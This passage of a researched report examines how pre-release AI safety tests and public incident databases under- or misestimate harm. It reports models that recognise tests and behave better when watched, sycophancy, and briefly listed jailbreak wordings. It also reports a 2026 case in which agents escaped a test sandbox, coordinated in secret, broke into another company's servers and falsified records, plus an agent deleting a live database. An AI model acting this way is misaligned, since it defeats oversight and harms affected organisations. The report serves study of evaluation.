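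| Problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but seldom test for as safety risks | 5 | 2% |
| Failures that nobody has foreseen | 2 | 1% |

GPT-4o's sycophancy fits the third row best, since OpenAI's researchers knew about the problem but the release tests didn't cover it. The review counts published benchmarks whether or not any developer relies on them, and developers also use red teams, which can explore more freely. But only about a third of the 210 benchmarks come with a statement of their blind spots, so readers often can't tell what a benchmark result leaves out.

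OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its release tests. The new tests should catch the same failure next time, but they won't catch one that nobody has thought to measure. The automated audit in OpenAI's deployment simulation is a more general remedy.

### Measuring a stand-in for harm

The GPT-4o trial used users' approval as a proxy for their welfare. Safety benchmarks also rely on proxies, usually several in a row. Their designers turn a broad idea such as safety into a set of prompts, judge the model's replies, and reduce the judgments to a number. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm. They found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks mainly report the share of tests passed or failed. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those include a principled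 justification for the cutoffs between levels.

An invented example shows how much a single score can hide. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts concern a situation that arises in 100 of every 100,000 real conversations, and the other half concern one that arises in a single conversation per 100,000. Model A fails 1% of the first kind and 19% of the second. Model B does the reverse. Both have a failure rate of 10% on the benchmark, but in use they differ widely:

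Model A: 100 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.19 = 1.19 failures per 100,000 conversations

Model B: 100 × 0.19 + 1 × 0.01 = 19.01 failures per 100,000 conversations

Model B fails 16 times as often, but model A could still be worse if the rarer situation is far more dangerous.

Two studies started from documented harm and worked backwards to the safeguards. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's incident monitor, and assigned each the one failure that seemed most directly responsible.

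| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How an organisation deployed, designed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

They conclude that testing models is necessary but cannot by itself anticipate the kinds of harm to children that people most often report. Their best example is the death by suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had talked for months with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. A relationship like that can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a rule, so a test that scores one reply at a time would not detect the danger. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 use single, isolated exchanges.

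Despite its title, the study did not run any benchmarks or record whether the systems involved had passed any. Many were not chatbots. One was a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore that mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The coding is also uncertain. When two people independently coded a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on the main failure was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call these results provisional.

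A bigger problem is that the 85% of incidents outside the "model behaviour" group include some that a test could have predicted. Snap put a chatbot called My AI into an app with many young users, and it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues class this as a deployment failure, but the Washington Post uncovered it by testing the chatbot. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues class this as misuse, but anyone who tried the app before its release would have seen that it could make such images. The figures are therefore weaker evidence that testing can't work than that developers should test whole products, with the people likely to use or abuse them in mind.

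In the second study, *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing safeguards would have caught failures that had already happened. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and found 68 harmful chatbot conversations for which enough of the text was public. They wrote a version of each conversation in which the chatbot behaves properly, then ran both versions through ten moderation systems, which screen messages for harmful content, and three general-purpose language models. The table gives some of the results.

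| Screening system | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The moderation systems caught between 10% and 76% of the harmful conversations. LLM Guard caught the most, but it also flagged about half of the corrected ones. One reason for the misses is that more than a third of the incidents involved false information, and a filter without access to the facts cannot recognise a false statement. For example, an airline's chatbot uses no offensive words when it promises a discount the airline doesn't offer. Other failures showed only over several messages, but many of the systems read only one message at a time. The general-purpose models did better, but the researchers helped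 them by providing a list of hazards drawn from the same incidents.

RealHarm tested filters that run while a chatbot is in use, so its results apply only indirectly to tests before release. They suggest that safeguards built around standard categories, such as hate and violence, will miss much of what goes wrong in practice. However, the sample probably makes filters look worse than they are, because its 68 incidents had all got past whatever protection was in place, and conversations that a filter stopped would not be included. Le Jeune and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI testing, warn that the collection is too small to serve as a quantitative benchmark.

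Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of the incidents in RealHarm to flaws in the model, while Jiao and colleagues attribute 15% of theirs to the model's behaviour. The difference may come largely from how the incidents were selected. RealHarm includes only chatbot conversations that harmed the company running the chatbot, whereas Jiao and colleagues include incidents in which any AI system affected a child. Even without biases in what people report, neither percentage would be a good estimate of the share of all failures that better model tests would prevent.

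### Too few prompts, or the wrong ones

Even a test that measures the right thing may use too few cases or unsuitable ones. Kaur gives three conditions that a test must meet before its result can support a claim about use:

1. The test has enough trials to detect the failure.
2. The test inputs represent what the model will meet in use.
3. Good results carry over to inputs outside the test, so that a pass is more than a sign that the model has learned to pass.

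A test can miss a rare failure because it has too few prompts. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and the test has 520 independent prompts. The chance that the test finds no harmful answers is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59.4%, so it is more likely to miss the fault than to find it. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 3,000 prompts to cut the chance of a miss to 5%.

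The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts and would still miss the fault about 12% of the time. The tester would need almost 30,000 prompts for a fault that appears once in 10,000.

Adding more prompts to a test doesn't help if they don't resemble real use. A fault might appear only in a type of request that makes up most of real use but almost none of the test. The model could then pass a very long test and still fail often in use. Tests can also miss failures when a model has learned to refuse only particular wordings. Attackers have got past such refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play.

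An attempt by skilled testers can provide much more evidence than an ordinary prompt. In an example with invented numbers, Kaur imagines a red team that gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. A tester using ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 of them to get the same amount of evidence on whether a model fails once in 1,000 times or once in 2,000. But if the red team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. Interpreting a team's failure therefore requires knowing how often it breaks acceptable models as well as dangerous ones. A team's whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on what the team learned from the last.

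The main fault in the GPT-4o trial was its scoring rule. The three conditions don't cover this fault because Kaur takes the scoring rule as given. OpenAI would still have missed the sycophancy even if it had recruited enough users, chosen them at random and found that their approval carried over to everyone else.

### Models that behave differently in tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. A model that recognizes it is being tested may not, and researchers have found more of this evaluation awareness as models have improved. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites an early case from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus was being tested on finding information in a long text and reasoned, without prompting, that it might be in a test. Another team later showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 records of tests, and it could often identify the ones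 that tested its values and say what they were for.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a summary of a talk by the head of Apollo Research, reports that the rate at which models showed awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model trained by trial and reward. Some models looked for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found the same awareness in several Chinese models and scored Kimi K2.6 at 60%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The trend is not uniform, however. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did not often say it was convinced that it was in a safety test.

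These percentages are hard to compare because researchers use different tests and definitions. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for this inside six open models.

Researchers used 16 pairs of prompts that were alike except that one referred to a real user and the other to an evaluation. From the differences in each model's internal activity, they built a probe, a formula that rates how test-like the model's state is. They then tried the probe on new prompts, half from real chats and half from MASK, the honesty test that xAI used for Grok. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe rated the MASK prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time in every model, when read at the stage of processing where it worked best. Guessing would be right half the time.

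The models' written answers gave little sign of this. Each model wrote 3,000 answers to MASK prompts, and a separate model detected no hint of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The models were hardly more likely to mention testing on the prompts that the probe rated as most test-like than on the others. But when the researchers artificially shifted the models' internal activity in the test-like direction, three of the four models they tried mentioned testing more often. In the models whose training they could follow stage by stage, a weaker form of the signal was present before the developers trained them to act as assistants.

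If that pattern holds for larger commercial models, evaluators can't rely on a model's written reasoning to judge whether it has recognised a test. However, the largest of the study's six models has 49 billion parameters, and other researchers have warned that such probes may partly respond to the format of a prompt. Heidari and colleagues also did not show that the models behaved better when the signal was stronger.

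The evidence on that last point is mixed. Hobbhahn reported that removing a model's awareness of a test made covert bad behaviour more common, and that adding awareness made it less common. This is stronger evidence than the gap in the blackmail study because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, whereas the blackmail study relied on Claude Opus 4 to label which runs were tests. Among the papers that Heidari and colleagues cite, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) report only a limited effect on behaviour, while Aranguri and Bloom (2026) report that awareness makes models look safer than they are.

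When awareness does improve behaviour, the error can be large. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, x its misbehaviour rate in those runs, and y its rate in the others. The test will measure

a·x + (1 − a)·y

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of those runs, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. The measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If the model almost never mistakes real use for a test, its rate in use will be close to 10%. Running more trials only makes the 2.8% estimate more precise. This is why *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes benchmark scores for models that recognise tests as optimistic upper bounds on their safety. A model could also behave worse in a test than in use because it takes the scenario for fiction, but researchers have worried mostly about tests that make models look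 safer than they are.

Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 system card from Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned so often that it was in a test. Developers have responded to the problem of models recognising tests by making the tests more difficult to recognise. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to the company's automated stress-testing tool and changed it to make the conversations more realistic. OpenAI's replays of real chats go further, since they give the model few clues that it is being tested.

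### What would make a test rigorous?

Test results from before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". A rigorous test would have to narrow that gap or estimate its size, and critics complain that developers' reports often do neither.

OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3, a model it released in April 2025. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats, but it did not explain why it had concluded that o3 was still below that level, or what result would have changed its mind. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests and got better results from the model, raising its score on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion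 that the model was not dangerous turned out to be right, but its tests had not justified it.

Kaur looked at nine public safety documents from developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine documents had enough information to judge how independent the prompts were of one another.

Before a test, a developer could name the harm it is worried about and say what result would stop the release. It could also try the test on a model known to have the fault, which Kaur calls a positive control. If the test misses the fault in that model, a clean result on the new model means little. The developer could then publish the counts, list the risks the test leaves out, and check the result against real use after release. Yu and colleagues also suggest adding a safety margin, as engineers do, by assuming that the failure rate in use is higher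 than the rate in the test. These steps would not reveal a failure that nobody had imagined, but they would have exposed OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test, because its own rules already named sycophancy as a failure.

Defenders of testing can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that a test doesn't have to forecast a failure rate to be useful, because a developer can reasonably hold a model back on much weaker evidence. Kaur's rule is that if releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the developer should release a model only when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L.

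The unease of OpenAI's expert testers could have been enough under this rule. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that experts feel something is off with 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Once they have voiced their unease, the chance of a serious fault is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

The odds that the update was bad are then 1 to 3, so OpenAI should have waited if a bad release would do more than three times as much harm as a needless delay. It could have decided this without knowing how many users the update would flatter, or how often. OpenAI has since accepted something like this argument, and has committed to blocking releases based on experts' impressions even when the metrics look good.

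The drawback of that policy is that three out of four delayed updates in this example would be sound. Testers find some failure in almost every model, so a developer that stopped for every failure would release almost nothing. It has to judge which failures matter, which requires at least a rough idea of how often they would occur and how much harm they would do.

The reply is also weaker when a developer uses a test with no failures to justify a release. Kaur considers a regulator that thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator starts out thinking the harm rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000, which is unacceptable, or one in 2,000, which is acceptable. It would need about 9,200 prompts without a failure before allowing the release.

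## What can reported incidents tell us about how often AI does harm?

If tests can't forecast how often a model will do harm, another approach is to release it and count the harm that people report. Several organisations keep public records of AI incidents, and their totals have been rising. But these totals depend on how much people use AI and what share of failures they report, as well as on how often AI fails.

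### Five public records

The best-known incident databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The newest database, the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), covers only AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes its 487 records, which run to early September 2026.

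| Record | What it holds | Who adds entries | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,460 incidents | Contributors send reports and editors review them | News articles, with some court filings, research papers and social media posts |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Language models sort news stories | News articles |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | People review entries by hand | Public sources, mostly news and trade media |
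| MIT AI Incident Tracker | AIID incidents, relabelled by cause, type of risk and severity | MIT researchers | The AIID |
| AIR | 487 records of failures and weaknesses in AI agents | Researchers at the software company Anaconda | 17 channels, including other databases, security advisories, research and the press |

A small group of people sends most of the AIID's reports. Of the 5,866 reports it had received, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most contributors had sent only one report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The busiest were current or former editors of the database. Most contributors send in articles about incidents that they come across, so the count partly measures what these people read.

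The OECD's monitor uses software that often records the same event more than once. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later can become a new incident. It also records general articles about a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in which chatbots in the United States had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

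Human editors avoid many of these duplicates but still have to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. An editor could enter the scandal as one incident or enter each family's case separately, which would make the total much larger.

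Many entries don't describe harm. In 285 of AIR's 487 records, somebody reported a weakness to the developer or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those involved real harm. Most of the 285 are closer to published test failures than to incident reports. Some AIID entries also describe safety tests, including three of the 12 entries for 2025 that matched the search on chatbots and self-harm.

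### The path into a record

An incident has to pass through several stages before it enters any of these records, and each stage excludes some kinds of harm.

1. Somebody has to notice the harm. People are unlikely to notice slow or thinly spread harm, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking among those who rely on chatbots. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents and warn that cumulative harms seldom reach databases built around single events.
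2. Somebody has to connect the harm with AI. A person whose loan application fails may not know that software made the decision. Even when people know that AI was involved, they may be unable to show that the harm would not have happened without it.
3. Somebody has to write the incident down, and the record has to survive. A company may keep too few logs to show what its system did, or may lose them.
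4. Whoever knows about the incident has to tell others. Developers have little incentive to publicise problems they find in their own products, and laws require them to report only a few kinds. Students and employees may hide their use of AI if the rules forbid it.
5. A database has to pick up the report and accept it. AIR's curators searched in English, so they probably missed failures that only foreign newspapers covered. They also left out deepfakes, which fall outside the registry's subject.

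A fatal crash involving a driverless car usually gets through all five stages. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such crashes with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The table shows how each might fare.

| Stage | Fatal driverless-car crash | Unfair credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Witnesses and police see it at once | Each applicant sees only one refusal |
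| Connected with AI | The car was driving itself | The bank doesn't explain its decision |
| Written down | Police and the company keep records | Nobody searches the bank's files for a pattern |
| Disclosed | A regulator investigates | The bank stays silent, and no applicant can afford to sue |
| Captured | Many newspapers cover it | No journalist has written about it |

The losses compound from stage to stage. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of the crashes that reach each of the five stages pass it, but only 30% of the credit cases do. Then about 59% of the crashes (0.9⁵) enter the record, compared with about 0.24% of the credit cases (0.3⁵). If there were 1,000 of each, the database would hold about 590 crashes and two credit cases.

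Li and colleagues suspect that deepfakes are over-represented for similar reasons, because they are sensational and the public understands them fairly well. Malicious use, much of it involving deepfakes, contributed to 198 of their 499 incidents, more than any other cause in the databases. It may not be the most common cause of harm overall.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

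recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × reporting rate

More use or more press coverage raises the number of reported incidents even if AI has become no more dangerous. Calculating the harm per use requires knowing how often a system is used and what share of harms get reported, and for most AI systems neither figure is public.

Driverless cars are a partial exception. The American road-safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, and the industry publishes estimates of the distance its cars have driven. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property and injured nobody. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025.

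2024: 537 / 57 ≈ 9.4 crashes per million miles

2025: 1,021 / 187 ≈ 5.5 crashes per million miles

The count almost doubled while the crash rate fell by about 40%. The mileage for 2025 is a rough extrapolation, partly from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator. But the rate still fell as long as the cars drove more than about 108 million miles that year.

The same method produces much less certain estimates for chatbots and self-harm. The team estimated that people in the United States sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%, although the number rose.

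Nobody had counted these conversations, so the team started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and assumed the same rate for other companies' chatbots. It took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's assessment of its models on "challenging" conversations. This probably makes the estimates of harm too high, since a model should do better in easier conversations. The team calculated a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell while use rose, a 10% chance that the problem was getting worse, and a 32% chance that the trend was too uncertain to classify.

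The estimated rate therefore came from a developer's assessment of its own models, combined with usage figures. The incident databases supplied only a minimum number of harms, which was too far below the estimate to affect it much.

The frequency of deliberate attacks is even harder to estimate, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and victims seldom report failed attempts. The team could not tell whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were becoming more harmful. In one set of security data, breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The team thinks the fall mostly reflects noise and changes in which organisations contributed data.

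### An index that allows for growing use

Researchers have also tried to adjust incident counts for use across all of generative AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure like road deaths per mile driven. They could not calculate a rate, so they compared how fast incidents and use had grown.

Their incident index averages four series: generative-AI incidents in the AIID, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures on enforcement against abuse, such as the number of accounts Anthropic has banned. Their usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which they count twice. Each series starts at 1 in 2023 if it has data for that year. By 2025 the incident index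 had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26.

3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.20

Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When the researchers left out one series at a time, the ratio of incidents to use for 2025 ranged from 0.11 to 0.31. When they left out two at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions, and they attribute the exception partly to missing data for 2023.

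The result looks stable, but Trout and colleagues list many biases that recalculating in this way can't remove. These are the main ones.

| Source of bias | What happens to the data | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI attracts more press attention | Contributors send the AIID more reports | Raises it |
| AI failures become routine | Journalists cover a smaller share of them | Lowers it |
| Companies get better at detecting abuse | They ban more accounts and remove more content | Raises it |
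| Reasoning models process more text for each task | Use appears to grow faster than it has | Lowers it |
| The legal market responds to AI | The number of lawsuits changes for reasons other than harm | Unclear |

Trout and colleagues suspect that in the AIID, growing under-reporting far outweighs growing attention, which would make AI look safer than it is. If the share of failures recorded fell from 5% to 1%, the ratio would fall by 80% even if AI were no more reliable. However, the ratio still falls to 0.31 when the AIID is excluded, so under-reporting there can't be the whole explanation.

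The only comparison that takes both incidents and usage from one company's data shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's enforcement figures grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of enforcement to messages fell by about 12%. OpenAI may have become better at finding abuse, in which case the true improvement was larger. The enforcement figures also include harm that the company prevented. The lawsuits in the main index include copyright disputes over training data, which are not failures in use.

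The researchers claim only that use is growing much faster than incidents, and they note that three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend statistically. The ratio also doesn't measure severity, and the researchers argue that the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Even if each use has become safer, the incident index nearly quadrupled in two years.

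### Do reports confirm what experts expect?

Incident records might still show which dangers are most common, and so whether experts worry about the right ones. OWASP, a software-security organisation, ranks the ten most important security risks in applications built on language models, and companies use the list to decide what to defend against. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), two leaders of the project, checked the experts' views against 7,714 records.

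About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks. Lambros and Wilson used three language models to sort the records into the same 20 categories, which gave them 6,639 usable labels. They then corrected the counts for labelling errors and ranked the risks by frequency. Agreement between this ranking and the practitioners' was 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so there may have been no real agreement. These were the five largest mismatches.

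| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank from records | Explanation from Lambros and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in text that a model reads) | 1 | 12 | Developers defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed |
| Planting false information in an agent's long-term memory | 4 | 16 | The threat is too new to have many records |
| Attacks through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools | 7 | 16 | The threat is too new to have many records |
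| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | The records contain many deepfakes and much AI-written disinformation |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 | The category is broad and overlaps with misinformation |

The low rank of prompt injection could mean that the experts exaggerated the danger, or that their warnings led developers to build defences that stopped most attacks. The records can't show which explanation is right, because failed attacks seldom leave a public trace. For the two new threats, waiting for enough incidents to confirm the experts' view would defeat the purpose of a warning. Leaks of sensitive information, however, are near the top of each ranking.

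The study is a weaker test of the experts than one would expect from its thousands of records, because about 95% of the labelled records came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which list flaws whether or not anyone has used them to do harm. Only 342 came from AIAAIC, which covers harm more broadly. The explanation for the last mismatch is also incomplete. The weapons category had 863 records, so most must have come from the vulnerability databases, which probably contain few deepfakes.

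The labels were unreliable in places too. Only 13% of the records that the language models put in one category belonged there. Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking "robust" because they tried four large language models, and none labelled the records better than the existing method or changed the order. But three of the four had sorted the records originally, so this is only limited evidence that the ranking from records doesn't depend on which model did the labelling, and it isn't evidence that the experts were right.

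Given these problems, it seems reasonable that the 2026 list, as Lambros and Wilson describe it, gives three quarters of the weight to the experts' votes and one quarter to the records. The records could then move a risk up or down the list but could rarely outweigh the votes.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Comparing two lists of incidents is one way to estimate how many are missing from the records. The method is called capture–recapture, and ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

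For an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that list A has 200 AI incidents and list B has 150, and that 30 incidents appear on both. List A contains 30 of the 150 incidents on list B, or 20%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, its 200 entries are 20% of the total:

estimated total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different incidents, out of an estimated total of 1,000. The estimated reporting rate is therefore 32%, and about 680 incidents are missing from both lists. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% range of about 700 to 1,300.

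This calculation only works if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases fail that condition because they draw on many of the same newspapers. Suppose both lists take all their entries from newspapers, and newspapers cover only one AI incident in ten. An incident that no newspaper covers can't appear on either list, so the calculation misses it. It estimates 1,000 incidents, the number that newspapers covered, when the true total is 10,000. The lists would then appear to contain 32% of all incidents when they contain only 3.2%.

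Both lists are also more likely to include the most dramatic incidents that newspapers cover, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further. The MIT tracker is an extreme case because all its incidents come from the AIID, so comparing the two would suggest that the AIID had missed nothing.

Poor matching causes the opposite error. If the analyst failed to recognise ten of the 30 shared incidents because the lists described them differently, the estimate would rise to 200 × 150 / 20 = 1,500. But shared sources are probably the bigger problem for the main AI databases. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among their 602 candidate records, but they warn that counting duplicates doesn't show how many events nobody disclosed or found. A more useful second list would come from outside the press, such as the private claims data that Trout and colleagues want insurers to share.

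### What incident records are good for

Incident reports can't provide a reliable rate of harm for AI as a whole, but one well-documented case is enough to show that a type of harm can happen. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

Many cases are less well documented. When Li and colleagues could not tell from a report whether anyone had suffered harm, they assumed that someone had. For example, one report described a chatbot that persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and the researchers classified it as if that had been the wrong decision. AIR counts an event as harmful only if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. It also requires a supporting quotation for every record, although a quotation proves only that somebody made the claim.

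Incident records are also useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for. Li and colleagues found one that was missing from the earlier lists of AI harms they had reviewed. Several magazines had received so many AI-written stories that their editors could not cope and stopped taking online submissions. Testing a model's stories one at a time would not reveal this harm, because it came from the number of stories.

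AIR shows a similar gap in tests of agents. It has 92 records of failures with no attacker, and 87 of them involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these records with InjecAgent, a published security test, and found that all 1,054 of its cases involved an attacker. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a customer's database when no one is attacking it. A developer who read the records could write tests for that kind of failure.

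Most incident reports contain too little information to trace the cause. After an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian for the first time, official investigators published their findings, and a later study identified 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. Most AI incidents have no such investigation. Richards and colleagues found that, since the AIID began tracking responses in 2023, those responsible have responded publicly to only 5.8% of new incidents.

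Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that to find out why an agent failed, investigators would need logs of its actions, its written reasoning, and details of the system and its tools. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent gives poor advice because a limit on requests has stopped it from looking up the customer's orders. An outsider who saw only the advice would probably blame the model. Public databases usually omit the logs, reasoning and system details because they are sensitive and companies can choose whether to share them.

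Incident records are a poor basis for ranking developers, because a company that invites outsiders to report flaws and then publishes them will have more entries than one that doesn't. A single researcher can also greatly affect the counts. Of the 336 AIR records in which a generative-AI agent took the action that mattered, 75 came mainly from one researcher's independent website. If that researcher had studied a different company's products, another company might have had the most entries.

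Comparisons between kinds of system can mislead for the same reason. Among those 336 records, 8% of the ones about simple assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of the ones about fully autonomous agents. Most of this difference came from how the cases had reached the registry, so it is weak evidence that autonomy makes AI more harmful. Of the 83 records about assistants, 76 were demonstrations or reports of weaknesses, which rarely involve harm. Excluding these from both groups leaves attacks in real use and failures without an attacker, where real harm occurred in six of seven cases for assistants and 30 of 33 for autonomous agents.

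## Did tests or disclosures give warning of the agent break-ins of 2026?

Most AI incidents leave little public evidence of what went wrong. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are an exception, because the organisations running the agents published long accounts of them and outside researchers investigated the largest one. Those accounts show who knew what beforehand, so we can check whether anyone had warning.

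### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it applies to released models, to measure the most these models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software, and then reached the internet through that server. They combined login details that people had left exposed online with previously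 unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. This let them run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories, as OpenAI describes in its technical report. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

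Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

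Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer required. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI first said they were looking for solutions to copy. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the answers were found, so the agents could have submitted the ones they already had, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

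One agent's written reasoning called the attack "arguably unauthorized", and METR found agents that joined in after recognising that it lay outside their task.

METR's investigation was limited. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied July 7–13, so they did not examine the earlier events in training or OpenAI's own response. They had to use AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, agents had falsified small parts of the record. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

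### Anthropic's models and three organisations

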